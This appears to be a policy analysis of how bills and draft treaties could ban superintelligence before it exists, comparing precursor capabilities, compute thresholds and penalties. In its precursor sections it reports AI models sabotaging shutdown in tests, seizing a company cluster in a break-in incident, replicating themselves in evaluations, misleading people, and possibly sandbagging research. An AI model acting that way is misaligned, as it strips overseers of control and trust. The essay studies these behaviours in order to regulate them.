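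OpenAI's safety policy requires safeguards before deployment for models it rates High, and during development for models it rates Critical. This division makes sense if the company can contain a High model but a Critical one might cause serious harm while still on the company's computers. A superintelligence would surely count as Critical.

The United States government has so far preferred voluntary testing shortly before release. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), directs officials to develop classified tests of AI models' cybersecurity skills. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

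A clause in the order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of the development or release of AI models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for this clause. David Sacks, an influential adviser outside the White House, secured the 30-day limit and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory. The clause only prevents officials from reading a licensing power into that section of the order, so Congress could still create one.

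Some commentators think licensing already exists in practice. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* argues that no leading company could sensibly refuse to take part, and the Center for American Progress reaches a similar conclusion from the administration's wider actions since April. Dean Ball suspects that officials classified the testing process to hide that they couldn't agree on a better threshold than 10^26 FLOP.

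Even if participation were compulsory, the government's access would begin late. A company that used a covered model internally for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, could use it to train a successor for five months before the 30 days began.

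## Which earlier capabilities a ban would have to restrict

Legislators who want a ban to take effect before superintelligence have to decide which earlier abilities or uses of AI it should restrict. A precursor capability is a good candidate if most routes to superintelligence, or to people losing control of AI, pass through it, and if it appears well before the point of no return. Inspectors must also be able to measure it, and governments must be able to restrict it without banning most useful AI.

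| Candidate | On most routes? | Early enough? | Measurable? | Separable from useful AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Yes, on the fast routes to superintelligence | Yes, if the line is well below full automation | Partly, from company records | Only if the law restricts a use and not an ability |
| Copying itself and obtaining resources | On many routes to loss of control | Probably | Yes, in simplified tests | The act is, the skills behind it are not |
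| Resisting shutdown | On most routes to loss of control | Yes, already seen in tests | Partly, since models may recognise tests | Yes |
| Offensive cyber ability | On many routes to loss of control | Yes, already present | Yes | Partly, by limiting access |
| Deceiving overseers | On most routes to loss of control | Yes, already seen in tests | Poorly | The conduct is, the skills behind it are not |
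| Long autonomous work | On nearly all routes | Yes, but with no obvious line | Up to about 16 hours | No |
| Design of biological or chemical weapons | No | Yes | Partly | Largely |

None of the seven capabilities passes every test. Automated AI research comes closest, provided the law restricts what companies use their models for. Most of the others matter because they make an AI system harder to stop, and they suit safety requirements better than they suit a trigger for a ban.

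### Automated AI research

A company could in principle reach superintelligence with human researchers alone, but progress would probably be slow enough for authorities to react to a later trigger. Barring a sudden human discovery, progress would be too fast for a ban triggered at superintelligence only if AI systems were doing the research. A restriction on automated research therefore targets the cases in which timing matters most.

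The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) that self-improvement is less likely than people generally assume, because an AI system able to improve itself would have much the same reasons to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear AI. He concludes that regulators should pay more attention to other risks. But his argument applies to systems that decide for themselves whether to do the research. At present companies decide, and a model that follows instructions will help to build its successor regardless of the consequences for itself. If Salib is right about more independent systems, they might deliberately do the research badly, which would slow progress but also mean they were deceiving their developers.

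Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) divide the skills needed for AI R&D into software engineering and research taste, which is judgement about which experiments are worth running. Their paper for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, finds clearer evidence of progress in engineering. For research taste, it cites an Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, in which the company's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers over a similar period of five to seven days. This is weak evidence about research in general, because it covers a single problem and comes from the company that sells the models.

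Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, while a simple METR forecast predicts that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The ban's trigger would have to be well below full automation to leave time for a response. A company can move through the lower levels of automation within months, as Anthropic did in 2026.

To measure automation, Fist and colleagues suggest recording how difficult the tasks staff give to AI are, how often people review or correct the results, and how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI. Companies could get most of this from their own logs. Cruder records, such as spending, can also be useful. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) discusses a chart showing that AI spending per researcher nearly quadrupled between July and late August. His best guess is that OpenAI's staff had gained access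 to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, an inspector with access to the company's accounts could have noticed that a powerful new model was in use about five weeks before its release, without running any tests.

American law requires companies to publish very little of this information. The Institute for Progress recommends voluntary publication rather than a legal requirement, which is reasonable for a policy of watching and preparing. If the figures triggered a ban, the law would have to require companies to disclose them to a regulator.

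### Copying, hacking and long autonomous work

An AI system that could copy itself to outside computers, and buy or steal the computing power to keep running, would be much harder to shut down. Copying itself would not make the system more intelligent, and its developer can already run as many copies as the available chips allow. Loss of control is also possible without self-copying. A system could do serious harm from inside the company, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor.

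Britain's AI Security Institute tests the skills a model would need to replicate itself, such as renting servers, obtaining money and copying weights out of a protected system. The success rate on its self-replication evaluations rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute ran these evaluations in controlled, simplified settings, and a model that can do most of the steps separately may still fail at the whole sequence. If an escape took ten independent steps and the model had a 60% chance at each, it would succeed about once in 165 attempts. With a 90% chance at each, it would succeed about once in three. A moderate improvement on the individual tests could therefore greatly increase the risk, especially at a company that runs thousands of copies.

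Some of this has already happened outside a test of self-replication. The Institute for Progress reports that OpenAI's models took over one of the company's own computing clusters during the July 2026 incident that ended with the break-in at Hugging Face.

Banning the skills a model would need to copy itself would be expensive, because AI systems that manage computers routinely rent servers and install software. But hardly any customer needs a model that copies its own weights without permission. A law could forbid such copying and require developers to contain any model capable of it.

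Offensive cyber ability contributes to many of the same dangers. A model may have to breach security to leave a restricted environment or disable its monitors, and people can use a model with this ability to steal the weights of other models. The ability is also comparatively easy to measure, since an attack either gains access or fails. The AI Security Institute built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that Mythos could take over a well-guarded company. OpenAI has since rated several of its models Critical for cybersecurity.

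The same skill lets defenders find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them. Governments could limit access to it, much as OpenAI already reserves its specialised security model for vetted customers. That would reduce misuse by outsiders, but it would not have prevented the July incident, which began in the developer's own test.

The ability to work autonomously for long periods is useful in almost any dangerous project, whether a model is building a successor or carrying out a hidden plan. METR's 50% time horizon rose from three and a half minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

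If legislators set a limit of 160 hours, roughly a working month, reaching it from 16 hours would take about 3.3 doublings. That would be about ten months at the 89-day doubling time that METR estimated in January 2026 for the period since 2024, or almost two years at the seven-month doubling time that Fist and colleagues use. METR would also need a set of month-long tasks and would have to pay skilled people to work through them, since the scale depends on how long people take.

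The main problem with a limit on autonomous work, which better tests would not solve, is that it would apply to law firms and software companies as much as to AI laboratories. Companies buy AI agents because the agents can work for hours without help.

### Resisting shutdown and deceiving overseers

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. The setting was artificial, and the model gained only the chance to finish its problems, but the test shows that resistance to shutdown can appear long before superintelligence.

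A rule against systems that resist being switched off would deprive customers of almost nothing, since nobody wants such a product. However, it would not delay superintelligence, because a company could comply fully and keep building more capable systems. The rule would help only if someone with authority over the system knew that it was time to switch it off.

A system that deceives its overseers could hide the deception from them. In OpenAI's tests, Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra have shown some ability to mislead people. A legal threshold for deception would be hard to set because inspectors can count only the attempts they detect. If a model and its successor each deceived inspectors 100 times, and the inspectors caught the first model 20 times and the successor five times, the successor would appear to deceive them only a quarter as often.

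Deceiving people requires understanding what they believe, which tutors and negotiators also need to do. Legislators would do better to forbid deception itself and require developers to provide evidence that their tests can detect it. Without that evidence, authorities could not rely on tests for the other abilities either.

### Biological and chemical weapons

According to the Institute for Progress, models available in August 2026 could design working viral genomes and significantly outperformed human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. These capabilities could contribute to an enormous number of deaths, but the danger comes mainly from misuse, and they are not obviously a step towards superintelligence. Skill at modifying viruses does not make a model better at AI research, and a company whose models refused every question about viruses could still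 build a superintelligence.

A hostile AI system might use a biological weapon, but it would need access to a laboratory or to people who had one, and it could do harm in many other ways. The case for restricting AI's ability to help develop such weapons does not depend on any view about superintelligence. Aguirre argues that an expert virology system should face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and does not act on its own. Governments could impose those restrictions without waiting for agreement on when a superintelligence ban should begin.

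### Lines that models have already crossed

Some precursor bans would cover products already on sale. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* would prohibit dangerous capabilities and precursors "such as automated AI research and hacking". Leahy and Alfour's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, also published by ControlAI, describes Claude Mythos as "already superhuman at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in computer systems". Read literally, the hacking ban would apply to Mythos and to every OpenAI model rated Critical.

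Legislators could make companies withdraw these models, which in OpenAI's case would include GPT-6.1 Terra, its inexpensive model for office work. Aguirre warns that withdrawing a system is extremely difficult once it is in use, especially once other developers have matched it. Even before release, a company that has spent heavily on a model will be under great pressure to use it.

The threshold could instead be set above today's best models. That would spare existing customers but use up some of the time an earlier trigger is meant to provide. For cybersecurity, legislators would also need a new definition, because Critical is already the highest level in OpenAI's policy.

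Another option is to leave the models on the market and restrict particular uses of them. ControlAI's plan partly does this by requiring companies to demonstrate, before they run an AI system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. A model could then have hacking skills as long as its developer could show that it would not use them. This is difficult to show because developers can predict so little about their models, but the requirement would not automatically outlaw every capable model.

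ControlAI's writers also use "precursor" in two ways. In the plan, it means abilities and uses of AI. Leahy and Alfour use it more broadly, for every tool, technique and resource critical to developing superintelligence, such as chips and existing AI systems. They oppose banning any of these in one country alone, because rival countries would keep the military, scientific and economic benefits. They want an international agreement that prohibits superintelligence and regulates and monitors its precursors, and that takes effect once enough countries have joined. Under their broader definition, a general ban on precursors would ban most of the AI industry.

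### Aguirre's rule for combined abilities

Aguirre's proposal in *Keep the Future Human* focuses on systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which he argues pose the most acute risks. A system can have one or two of these properties without the rest. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A model that only answers difficult questions on any subject is general and intelligent but not autonomous. A limited personal assistant may be autonomous and general but not especially intelligent.

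Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. In some cases executives could be personally and criminally liable. A developer could avoid the strictest rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, and courts could order a halt to work that clearly endangered the public. Licensing would follow, with stricter requirements for more capable systems. Aguirre wants to begin with liability because legislators could clarify it quickly, whereas the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect.

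This approach does well on the fourth test because most useful AI systems lack at least one of the three properties. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a regulator would not have to show that a system was superintelligent.

But Aguirre acknowledges that increasing one of these properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. As the ARC-AGI-3 results showed, software around a model can change what the model does without changing its weights. So a company could train a passive model under the lighter rules and connect it to tools later.

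A more serious gap concerns systems that do only AI research. Such a system might be highly autonomous and far better than any human researcher, and its developer could still call it narrow. Aguirre has an answer, since he separately says it would be wise to forbid AI that can autonomously improve itself, along with systems that replicate and evolve, are designed to escape, or are deliberately deceptive. His approach therefore still needs a list of forbidden abilities.

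Aguirre would also impose hard limits on computation, starting at 10^27 FLOP for training a system and 10^20 operations a second for running one. He estimates that a model like the original GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second to process text as fast as a person, so the limit on running a system would allow the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 such models at human speed. OpenAI's o3 did far more reasoning, and he estimates that it needed about 10^20 operations a second to match human speed on difficult puzzles, so the same limit would allow only one. How much automated research the limit permits therefore depends on how efficiently the models reason, and he expects that governments may have to tighten it as methods improve.

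### The Beijing statement and *A Narrow Path*

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on five "red lines". *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the signatories. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the participants presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm.

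Later that year, ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. The table compares its four conditions for safe development with the red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Concern | Beijing statement | *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|
| AI improving AI | Forbidden without explicit human approval and assistance | Forbidden where AI has a major role |
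| Copying or escape | No self-copying without explicit human approval and assistance | No AI capable of breaking out of its environment |
| Seeking power | No actions that unduly increase an AI's power and influence | No separate condition |
| Weapons | No substantial help with designing weapons of mass destruction | No separate condition |
| Cyberattacks | No ability to carry out seriously harmful attacks autonomously | No separate condition |
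| Deception | No ability to mislead designers or regulators consistently about the other lines | No separate condition |
| Unpredictable abilities | No separate line | No "unbounded" AI |
| General intelligence | No separate line | Kept below superhuman level at general tasks |

The Beijing list covers more kinds of harm, but it would not necessarily prevent superintelligence. Its rule on self-improvement applies to creating new systems with similar or greater abilities, but exempts work that people approve and assist. A company that told thousands of models to design a successor would have approved the work, and a few engineers keeping the computers running might count as assistance. Strictly read, the rule would therefore allow a company to race towards superintelligence and would stop only AI systems that acted on their own.

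*A Narrow Path* has no such exception, and its limit on general intelligence applies however a company reaches that level. Its condition on unbounded AI might turn out to be the strictest in the plan, because any developer would find it hard to meet at present. If a bounded system is one whose abilities its developer can establish in advance, few frontier models qualify, since most individual abilities do not follow a predictable trend.

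AI companies have already adopted some capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, and every policy METR studied in 2024 used such thresholds. Regulators could therefore borrow from existing tests. But companies generally treat a threshold as a reason to add safeguards, and adding safeguards requires less certainty than deciding to stop.

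### Where coding help becomes automated research

The strongest practical objection to restricting automated AI research is that there is no obvious point at which the automation begins. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, defines automation broadly as any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development. Some experts at the workshop regarded the use of AI for research as a "mundane extension of existing software tools". A law that used the report's broad definition could prohibit an engineer from asking a chatbot why a program had crashed.

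The tools have also improved gradually. An engineer might first use AI to complete a line of code, then to write a function, and finally to run an entire experiment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. Much of AI research is writing code, so a ban on AI-written code at laboratories would stop far more than the dangerous cases.

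*A Narrow Path* proposes banning AI from playing a "major role" in improving AI. A language model could still correct typing errors or write trivial functions, but it could not optimise its own parameters. Most research assistance falls between these examples. For instance, a program that searches for better training settings may take an engineer ten minutes to write and still improve the next model considerably.

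In a discussion of *A Narrow Path*, its supporters replied that the rule would cover only "found systems", meaning AI that developers produce through mathematical optimisation instead of writing it by hand. A critic objected, it seems rightly, that this still includes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. The definition exempts conventional software, but it cannot separate coding assistants from fully automated researchers, because both are found systems.

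Another approach is to restrict particular companies. A proposal on Willison's weblog would bar the laboratory with the top-ranked model from using it for frontier AI research, while giving everyone else access to it. The frontier could still advance, despite the proposal's claim that it would stop by definition, because a competitor could use the model to build a better one, and the former leader could then use the competitor's model to retake the lead. The rule might keep one company from getting far ahead, but it would not prevent superintelligence.

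The Institute for Progress raises the possibility of restricting research only above a certain speed, and proposes moving people and chips from the riskiest work to safety research and commercial applications. Such a rule would allow ordinary coding tools unless they caused an unusual acceleration. However, authorities would have to measure the acceleration as it happened, and the earlier example of the first five months showed that fast and slow feedback can look almost the same at the start.

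A more promising place to draw the line is between engineering and research taste. AI systems could write code and analyse results, but a person would have to choose each substantial experiment and review its results before approving the next. An engineer could still legally ask a model to write a test, but a company could not let agents choose, run and interpret experiments all night without approval.

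This rule would limit speed as well as assign responsibility. The number of experiments could not exceed

*experiments per day = reviewers × working hours ÷ hours per review.*

With 200 reviewers who each work seven hours a day and spend two hours on each experiment, a company could approve 700 experiments a day. Adding a million AI researchers would not raise that number. But if the reviewers spent only two minutes on each experiment, they could approve 42,000 a day, and the rule would hardly limit research. Regulators would need to check a sample of decisions to see whether reviewers ever rejected a proposal and whether they understood what they had approved.

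The law would also need to exempt experiments below a threshold of computing power, so that students and ordinary software companies would not need approval for every small test. Whether that exemption would be safe depends on how much researchers can learn from experiments far smaller than the largest models, which Whitfill and Wu's data did not settle. If small experiments are enough, a laboratory could divide its work into pieces below the threshold, so the threshold would have to apply to the total computing power the laboratory used for AI-designed experiments.

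Some cases would remain doubtful, such as when a researcher asks a model for ten ideas and approves the one it recommends without much thought. The researcher formally made the decision, but the model produced the idea and in effect selected it. Inspectors could check how often staff depart from the model's recommendations, but a low rate might only mean that the recommendations are good.

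## How bills and draft treaties reach the steps before superintelligence

Legislators can write a ban on superintelligence so that it applies before a superintelligence exists. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the United States Congress on 23 September 2026, uses nearly every method of doing this. Other bills and a draft treaty use fewer, and the size of training run at which each text starts to apply varies by a factor of a hundred.

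### How a drafter can move the trigger

One method is to punish attempts. Courts convict people of attempted murder when nobody has died, and they could convict a company of attempting to build a superintelligence while its best model was still far from one. American courts generally require proof that the defendant intended the result and took a substantial step towards it. Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a superintelligence, would be an easy case, but a company that described the same training run as work on a better office assistant would be much harder to convict.

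A law can also cover any system that "can easily be modified" into a forbidden one, which would include models just below the threshold. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, so a rule that excluded such changes would miss much of what a model can do. If easy modifications typically add six points on Epoch's index, the clause would make the ban apply about five months sooner, at a rate of 14 points a year. "Easily" is hard to define, since a modification that takes OpenAI a week might be impossible for a university. A drafter could replace the word with a number, for example by covering any modification that costs less than 1% as much as the original training. The clause would still apply only to models that somebody has already trained.

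Listing precursor capabilities makes a ban apply earlier, but the drafter has to choose whether to forbid an ability, an act or a use. "Able to carry out cyberattacks" covers a model that has never attacked anything, while "carries out unauthorised cyberattacks" applies only after the first attack.

Compute caps and requirements for advance permission apply before training. If the law requires permission, a prosecutor has to prove only that the training run took place without approval. A company that obeys the law must wait while officials decide.

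### The pause and the charters

The Sanders-Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI, with a licensing system to follow the pause. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were still in committee in November.

The pause would apply to systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’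 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that much computation to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The pause would therefore cover nearly every new flagship model without anyone having to judge how capable it was. A fixed cap weakens as algorithms improve, but if their efficiency tripled each year, the cap would weaken only ninefold over a two-year pause.

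The way the pause ends is a greater weakness. The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its prohibition until scientists agreed that development was safe, whereas the bill's pause would end once the new department had hired staff and issued rules. The president would appoint the department's head, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". A president with that view could end the pause quickly by filling the posts and issuing lenient rules, while one who wanted it to last could leave some posts empty. The permanent ban is more secure because, as Landes points out, Congress would have to pass another law to remove it.

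The pause also applies to development, so companies could presumably keep using the models they already had. Engineers could ask GPT-6 Astra or Claude to search for better algorithms and test each idea in a run below 10^25 operations. Whether the bill would allow this depends on its list of precursors.

### How the definition changed in September

Sanders and Casar changed their description of superintelligence between announcing the bill on 3 September and introducing it 20 days later. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their first summary, defined it as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The press release for the introduced bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds"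 human performance across "most domains". The release does not mention systems that could be modified to reach that level.

The table orders these definitions by how soon they would apply, and adds two others for comparison. S. 2938 is an earlier Senate bill on testing AI.

| Text | Required level | Required breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar, 3 September summary | Match or exceed humans, perhaps after easy modification | A broad range of domains or tasks |
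| S. 2938 | Match or exceed humans | Most domains |
| Sanders-Casar, 23 September release | Exceed humans | Most domains |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperform all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |

The 3 September wording would trigger the ban sooner. Suppose a court divides cognitive work into 20 domains, and a new model matches people in eight of them and exceeds them in five of those eight. A judge could reasonably call eight domains a broad range, which would make the model illegal under the 3 September wording, but under the other wording it would stay legal until it exceeded people in at least 11 domains.

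Neither document specifies whether "human" means an average adult or an expert, which could matter even more. If Ethan Mollick is right that Claude Fable 5.2 almost matches most experts, it is already close to meeting the first definition if "human" means an expert, and may already meet it if "human" means an average adult. Epoch found that Fable did not meet its standard for employees, which would give Anthropic a good defence under either wording.

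Both wordings describe something much less capable than what most researchers call superintelligence. A system slightly better than people in 11 of 20 domains would be closer to human-level AI. The permanent ban would therefore apply near the start of the window rather than at its end. This answers only part of the objection, because in the hypothetical example with a six-month window and a nine-month response, a ban triggered at human level still came three months too late.

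The bill's definition also covers systems capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The 3 September summary included disempowerment by "overthrowing or undermining" the American government, but the later release mentions only overthrowing it. An AI might undermine a government through propaganda or by hacking its computers long before it could overthrow one, so this change also moves the trigger later.

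### The list of precursors

The most important part of the bill for timing is its reported ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. HK01 also lists weapons design, along with evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. The first announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described the ban as covering systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands".

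These accounts also differ on what would happen if a system had one of the listed characteristics. Roll Call and HK01 describe the list as part of the prohibition. Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. A warning sign would help officials detect danger sooner, but they would still have to decide how to respond, which a prohibition would settle in advance.

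The exact wording matters most for automated AI research, the precursor that most affects how fast superintelligence could arrive. A company could argue that the phrase in Roll Call does not cover a model that designs a separate successor, because that model has not modified its own functions. Casar describes the bill more broadly. He told reporters that it targets recursive self-improvement, and in the release he said it would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

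But the phrase "instead of humans" could leave the same loophole as the red line on self-improvement that scientists agreed to in Beijing. A company could automate nearly all of its research and keep a few employees to approve the results.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is largely correct if the bill's list of traits forbids abilities. The release for the introduced bill cites evidence that models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. Deceiving people is even easier, since most chatbots can write a convincing lie.

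Casar nevertheless said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The bill may avoid the contradiction by treating precursors and superintelligence differently. According to the 3 September summary, the new agency would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as shutdown evasion and unauthorised cyberattacks, while destruction would be reserved for superintelligence. Tom's Guide reports that the department could also order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative.

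Customers would lose little if a model could no longer evade shutdown, but a model that could no longer find security flaws would also be less useful for defence. Officials would also have trouble checking that an ability was gone, since a model that seems to have lost it may only need better elicitation. Even after the department approved a model, someone else could restore it to its earlier state within days.

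### Penalties

HK01 describes the prohibition as covering the funding and possession of a forbidden system as well as its construction. A ban on funding could take effect before a company had bought any chips, and a ban on possession would cover a developer that realized only after training a system that it was forbidden.

Companies that broke the law could lose their right to operate, be dissolved and forfeit their assets, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". Decision-makers who acted recklessly could face up to 20 years in prison, and other employees could be banned from working in the industry for ten years. These penalties largely address the worry that AI companies would treat a fine as a cost of business.

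Recklessness generally means that a person knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. The standard would cover an executive who ignored staff warnings that the next run might produce a forbidden system, but not one who was unaware of the risk. The first summary would also punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause or the ban. This would clearly include a company that split one large run into several smaller ones to stay below 10^25 operations. But an executive who recklessly started a run that produced nothing illegal would probably not be guilty of an attempt, because courts usually require intent for that offence. The pause and the charters are more useful than the ban in such cases.

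Severe penalties can also make a vague law narrower. When a criminal statute is ambiguous, American courts tend to read it in the defendant's favour. A judge who might accept a broad reading of "most domains" in a permit dispute could insist on a narrow one before sending an executive to prison for 20 years. Prosecutors could far more easily prove that a company had used 10^25 operations without permission.

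### Testing first, and limits on data centres

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, under which developers of systems trained on more than 10^26 computing operations would take part in a federal evaluation programme. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that the programme would have to assess whether systems can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and modify themselves to escape human control. Officials would also have to draw up a plan for permanent oversight, including continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing.

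These are sensible things to look for, and the bill would make them faster to detect. But it would not ban a superintelligence that the programme found. Congress would still have to pass a law, perhaps within a few months, and the bill's ban on deployment without compliance applies only when a model leaves its developer's custody. S. 2938 is better understood as preparation for a ban, since a later statute could use the bill's tests and its powers to demand information.

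A bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, would act much earlier in the process. It would stop construction until Congress enacts legislation that protects the public from the dangers of AI. Inspectors can see a building site from the road, so they would detect new construction almost immediately. But the moratorium would not affect existing data centres, which are large enough to train today's leading models. It might also end on the day the superintelligence ban passed, if the ban counted as the protective legislation.

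Perrigo (2026) reported in September, in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, that Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligence. Any British ban would have to begin by giving officials compulsory access to models, because the country's AI Security Institute depends on the companies' consent for access. The ban would have limited effect alone, since most of the largest training runs take place in other countries. It could still affect London researchers at companies such as Google DeepMind if its restrictions on development covered research on algorithms.

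### The draft international agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23, whether or not anyone had recognised a superintelligence. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in advance, and inspectors would monitor clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforced these limits.

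The next table uses the earlier assumptions of a 90-day run, 40% of each chip's full speed and the 2025 price.

| Limit (FLOP) | Effect | H100s needed | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | S. 2938 requires evaluation | About 32,000 | $1 billion |
| 10^25 | The Sanders-Casar pause applies | About 3,200 | $100 million |
| 10^24 | The draft treaty forbids training | About 320 | $10 million |
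| 10^23 | The draft treaty forbids post-training | About 32 | $1 million |
| 10^22 | The draft treaty requires a declaration | About 3 | $100,000 |

If efficiency triples each year, a developer limited to 10^24 operations would need a little over four years to match what 10^26 operations can achieve now. The separate limit on post-training covers computation that a cap on main training runs alone would miss.

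The treaty would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Methods for training a large model on small groups of chips in many places, for instance, would make it harder to verify. This restriction is meant to stop the algorithmic progress that weakens every compute cap. Governments would find it the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a researcher can work out an idea on paper.

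Scher and colleagues want people to keep access to current, safe AI applications. In 2025 they believed their limits would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them at once, but warned that advances in AI could make the limits less effective. Since then, developers have released models that do a substantial share of AI research. A government that adopted the same text now would leave in use models that are much better at AI research, and would have to rely more heavily on the ban on research.

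| Text | Trigger | Stage | Precursors covered | Existing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar, permanent ban | AI that exceeds humans in most domains or could disempower humanity | Funding, development, possession and deployment | Weapons design, deception, self-modification, shutdown evasion and cyberattacks, in press accounts | Companies may have to remove dangerous capabilities |
| Sanders-Casar, pause and charters | 10^25 operations | Before development, and again before public deployment | None needed | Probably stay in use during the pause |
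| S. 2938 | 10^26 operations | Evaluation before deployment | Tests for autonomy and self-modification, without banning them | May stay on the market if developers comply |
| Data centre moratorium | Construction of a new data centre | Before chips are installed | None | Unaffected |
| Draft international agreement | 10^24 operations, or forbidden research | Chip clusters, training, post-training and research | Research towards superintelligence | Current applications stay available |

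### Definitions by outcome

The lawyer's essay on the online forum LessWrong has another objection, besides timing, to defining forbidden AI as whatever could cause human extinction. A court needs a fact it can establish, and the chance that a system will lead to extinction is a prediction on which experts disagree. An AI company could always find a distinguished witness to call the danger remote. The essay therefore recommends strict liability for reaching a specified risky state, whatever the developer intended, and suggests defining that state by capabilities such as autonomous replication and systematic deception. It cites export controls and product safety law, which already work this way.

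Max Tegmark uses the example of child labour to argue that campaigners do not have to write statutes. This is a good defence of the Statement on Superintelligence, but not of a bill that could send people to prison.

The second branch of the Sanders-Casar definition, which covers systems able to destroy or disempower humanity, is open to the lawyer's objection. Nobody can test that ability directly, so a prosecutor would have to infer it from lesser ones such as hacking and deception. It would make more sense for the law to name those abilities, as the precursor list does. The branch on systems that exceed humans in most domains is less vulnerable, because a court could compare people and machines on a set of tasks, though the two sides would argue over which tasks to choose.

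The law sometimes judges conduct by its likely outcome. Dangerous driving is a crime even if nobody is hurt, and juries decide what is dangerous without a list of forbidden manoeuvres. They can because they have long experience of cars and accidents, but no court has comparable experience of training runs that might end in superintelligence.

### Which texts would apply in time

Suppose the company in the earlier example, which never releases its models, trains one in January that can do AI research without supervision. In June that model builds a successor that exceeds people in most domains, and in September the successor builds a superintelligence. Each training run uses 5 × 10^25 operations.

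| Rule | When the company first breaks it |
|---|---|
| Ban using the Statement's definition | September |
| Sanders-Casar, permanent ban without the precursor list | June |
| Sanders-Casar, ban on precursors | January, if the list covers automated AI research |
| Sanders-Casar, pause | During the first training run |
| Draft international agreement | During the first training run |
| S. 2938 | Never |

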